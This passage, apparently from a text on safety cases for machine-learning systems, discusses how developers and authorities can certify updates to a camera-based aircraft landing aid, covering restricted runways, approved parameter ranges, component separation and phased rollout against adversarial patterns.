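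The opposite extreme would be to approve a system whose models keep changing. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an early plan for a later version of SMIRK, in which the networks in each car would retrain every night to suit it. A thousand such cars would produce 365,000 models a year. The published safety case relies on independent tests of a single fixed model on 208,884 images, and nobody could repeat those tests for every new model.

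Bloomfield and colleagues include "inability to certify and accept updated system" among their defeaters. They recommend that developers examine the risk of leaving a system unchanged as carefully as the risk of changing it, since a critical flaw may make delay the more dangerous choice. The comparison depends on the likelihood of an attack, because a hurried update exposes every landing approach to any new faults it contains, while the old weakness matters only if somebody exploits it. If nobody has yet used the pattern outside a laboratory, the developer may be right to wait for the full tests. Waiting becomes harder to justify once a panel with the pattern has appeared beside a real runway.

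The developer can make the conflict less severe through decisions that it takes before the first approval:

- **Restrict before repairing.** The operator can switch off the landing aid at an affected airport on the same day. This should not need a new approval if the approved configuration already includes a list of permitted runways that the operator may shorten.
- **Agree on a range.** Bloomfield and colleagues suggest identifying acceptable regions of change for parameters. In the example above, every alarm threshold from 5 to 8 metres keeps the undetected error within 10 metres, so the authority could approve the range once and let the developer choose within it. The developer would still have to measure the false-warning rate at the new setting.
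- **Separate the parts.** The comparison with satellite navigation is a few lines of conventional software, and a new pattern gives no reason to change it. If the safety argument rests mainly on that comparison and on the fallback, the authority can review a new model more quickly, because an error in the model matters less.

Separating the parts probably helps most, but the less the argument depends on the detector, the less the developer can claim for it. An authority may ask why the aircraft needs a camera at all if satellite navigation is reliable enough to check it. The developer would have to answer that two independent position estimates are safer than one, and that the landing aid withdraws when they disagree.

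Even an approved update takes time to reach every aircraft. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a phased release, so that faults show up on a few vehicles first. At 20 aircraft a week, a fleet of 200 would need ten weeks. Meanwhile, an attacker could buy or steal an updated unit, compare the new model with the old one to find what the developer had fixed, and attack an aircraft that still carried the old version. A phased release suits an update that improves accuracy, but if the update closes a weakness, the developer should test it on a few aircraft for as short a time as it can justify. The operator should keep the landing aid switched off at the affected airports until every aircraft has the new model.
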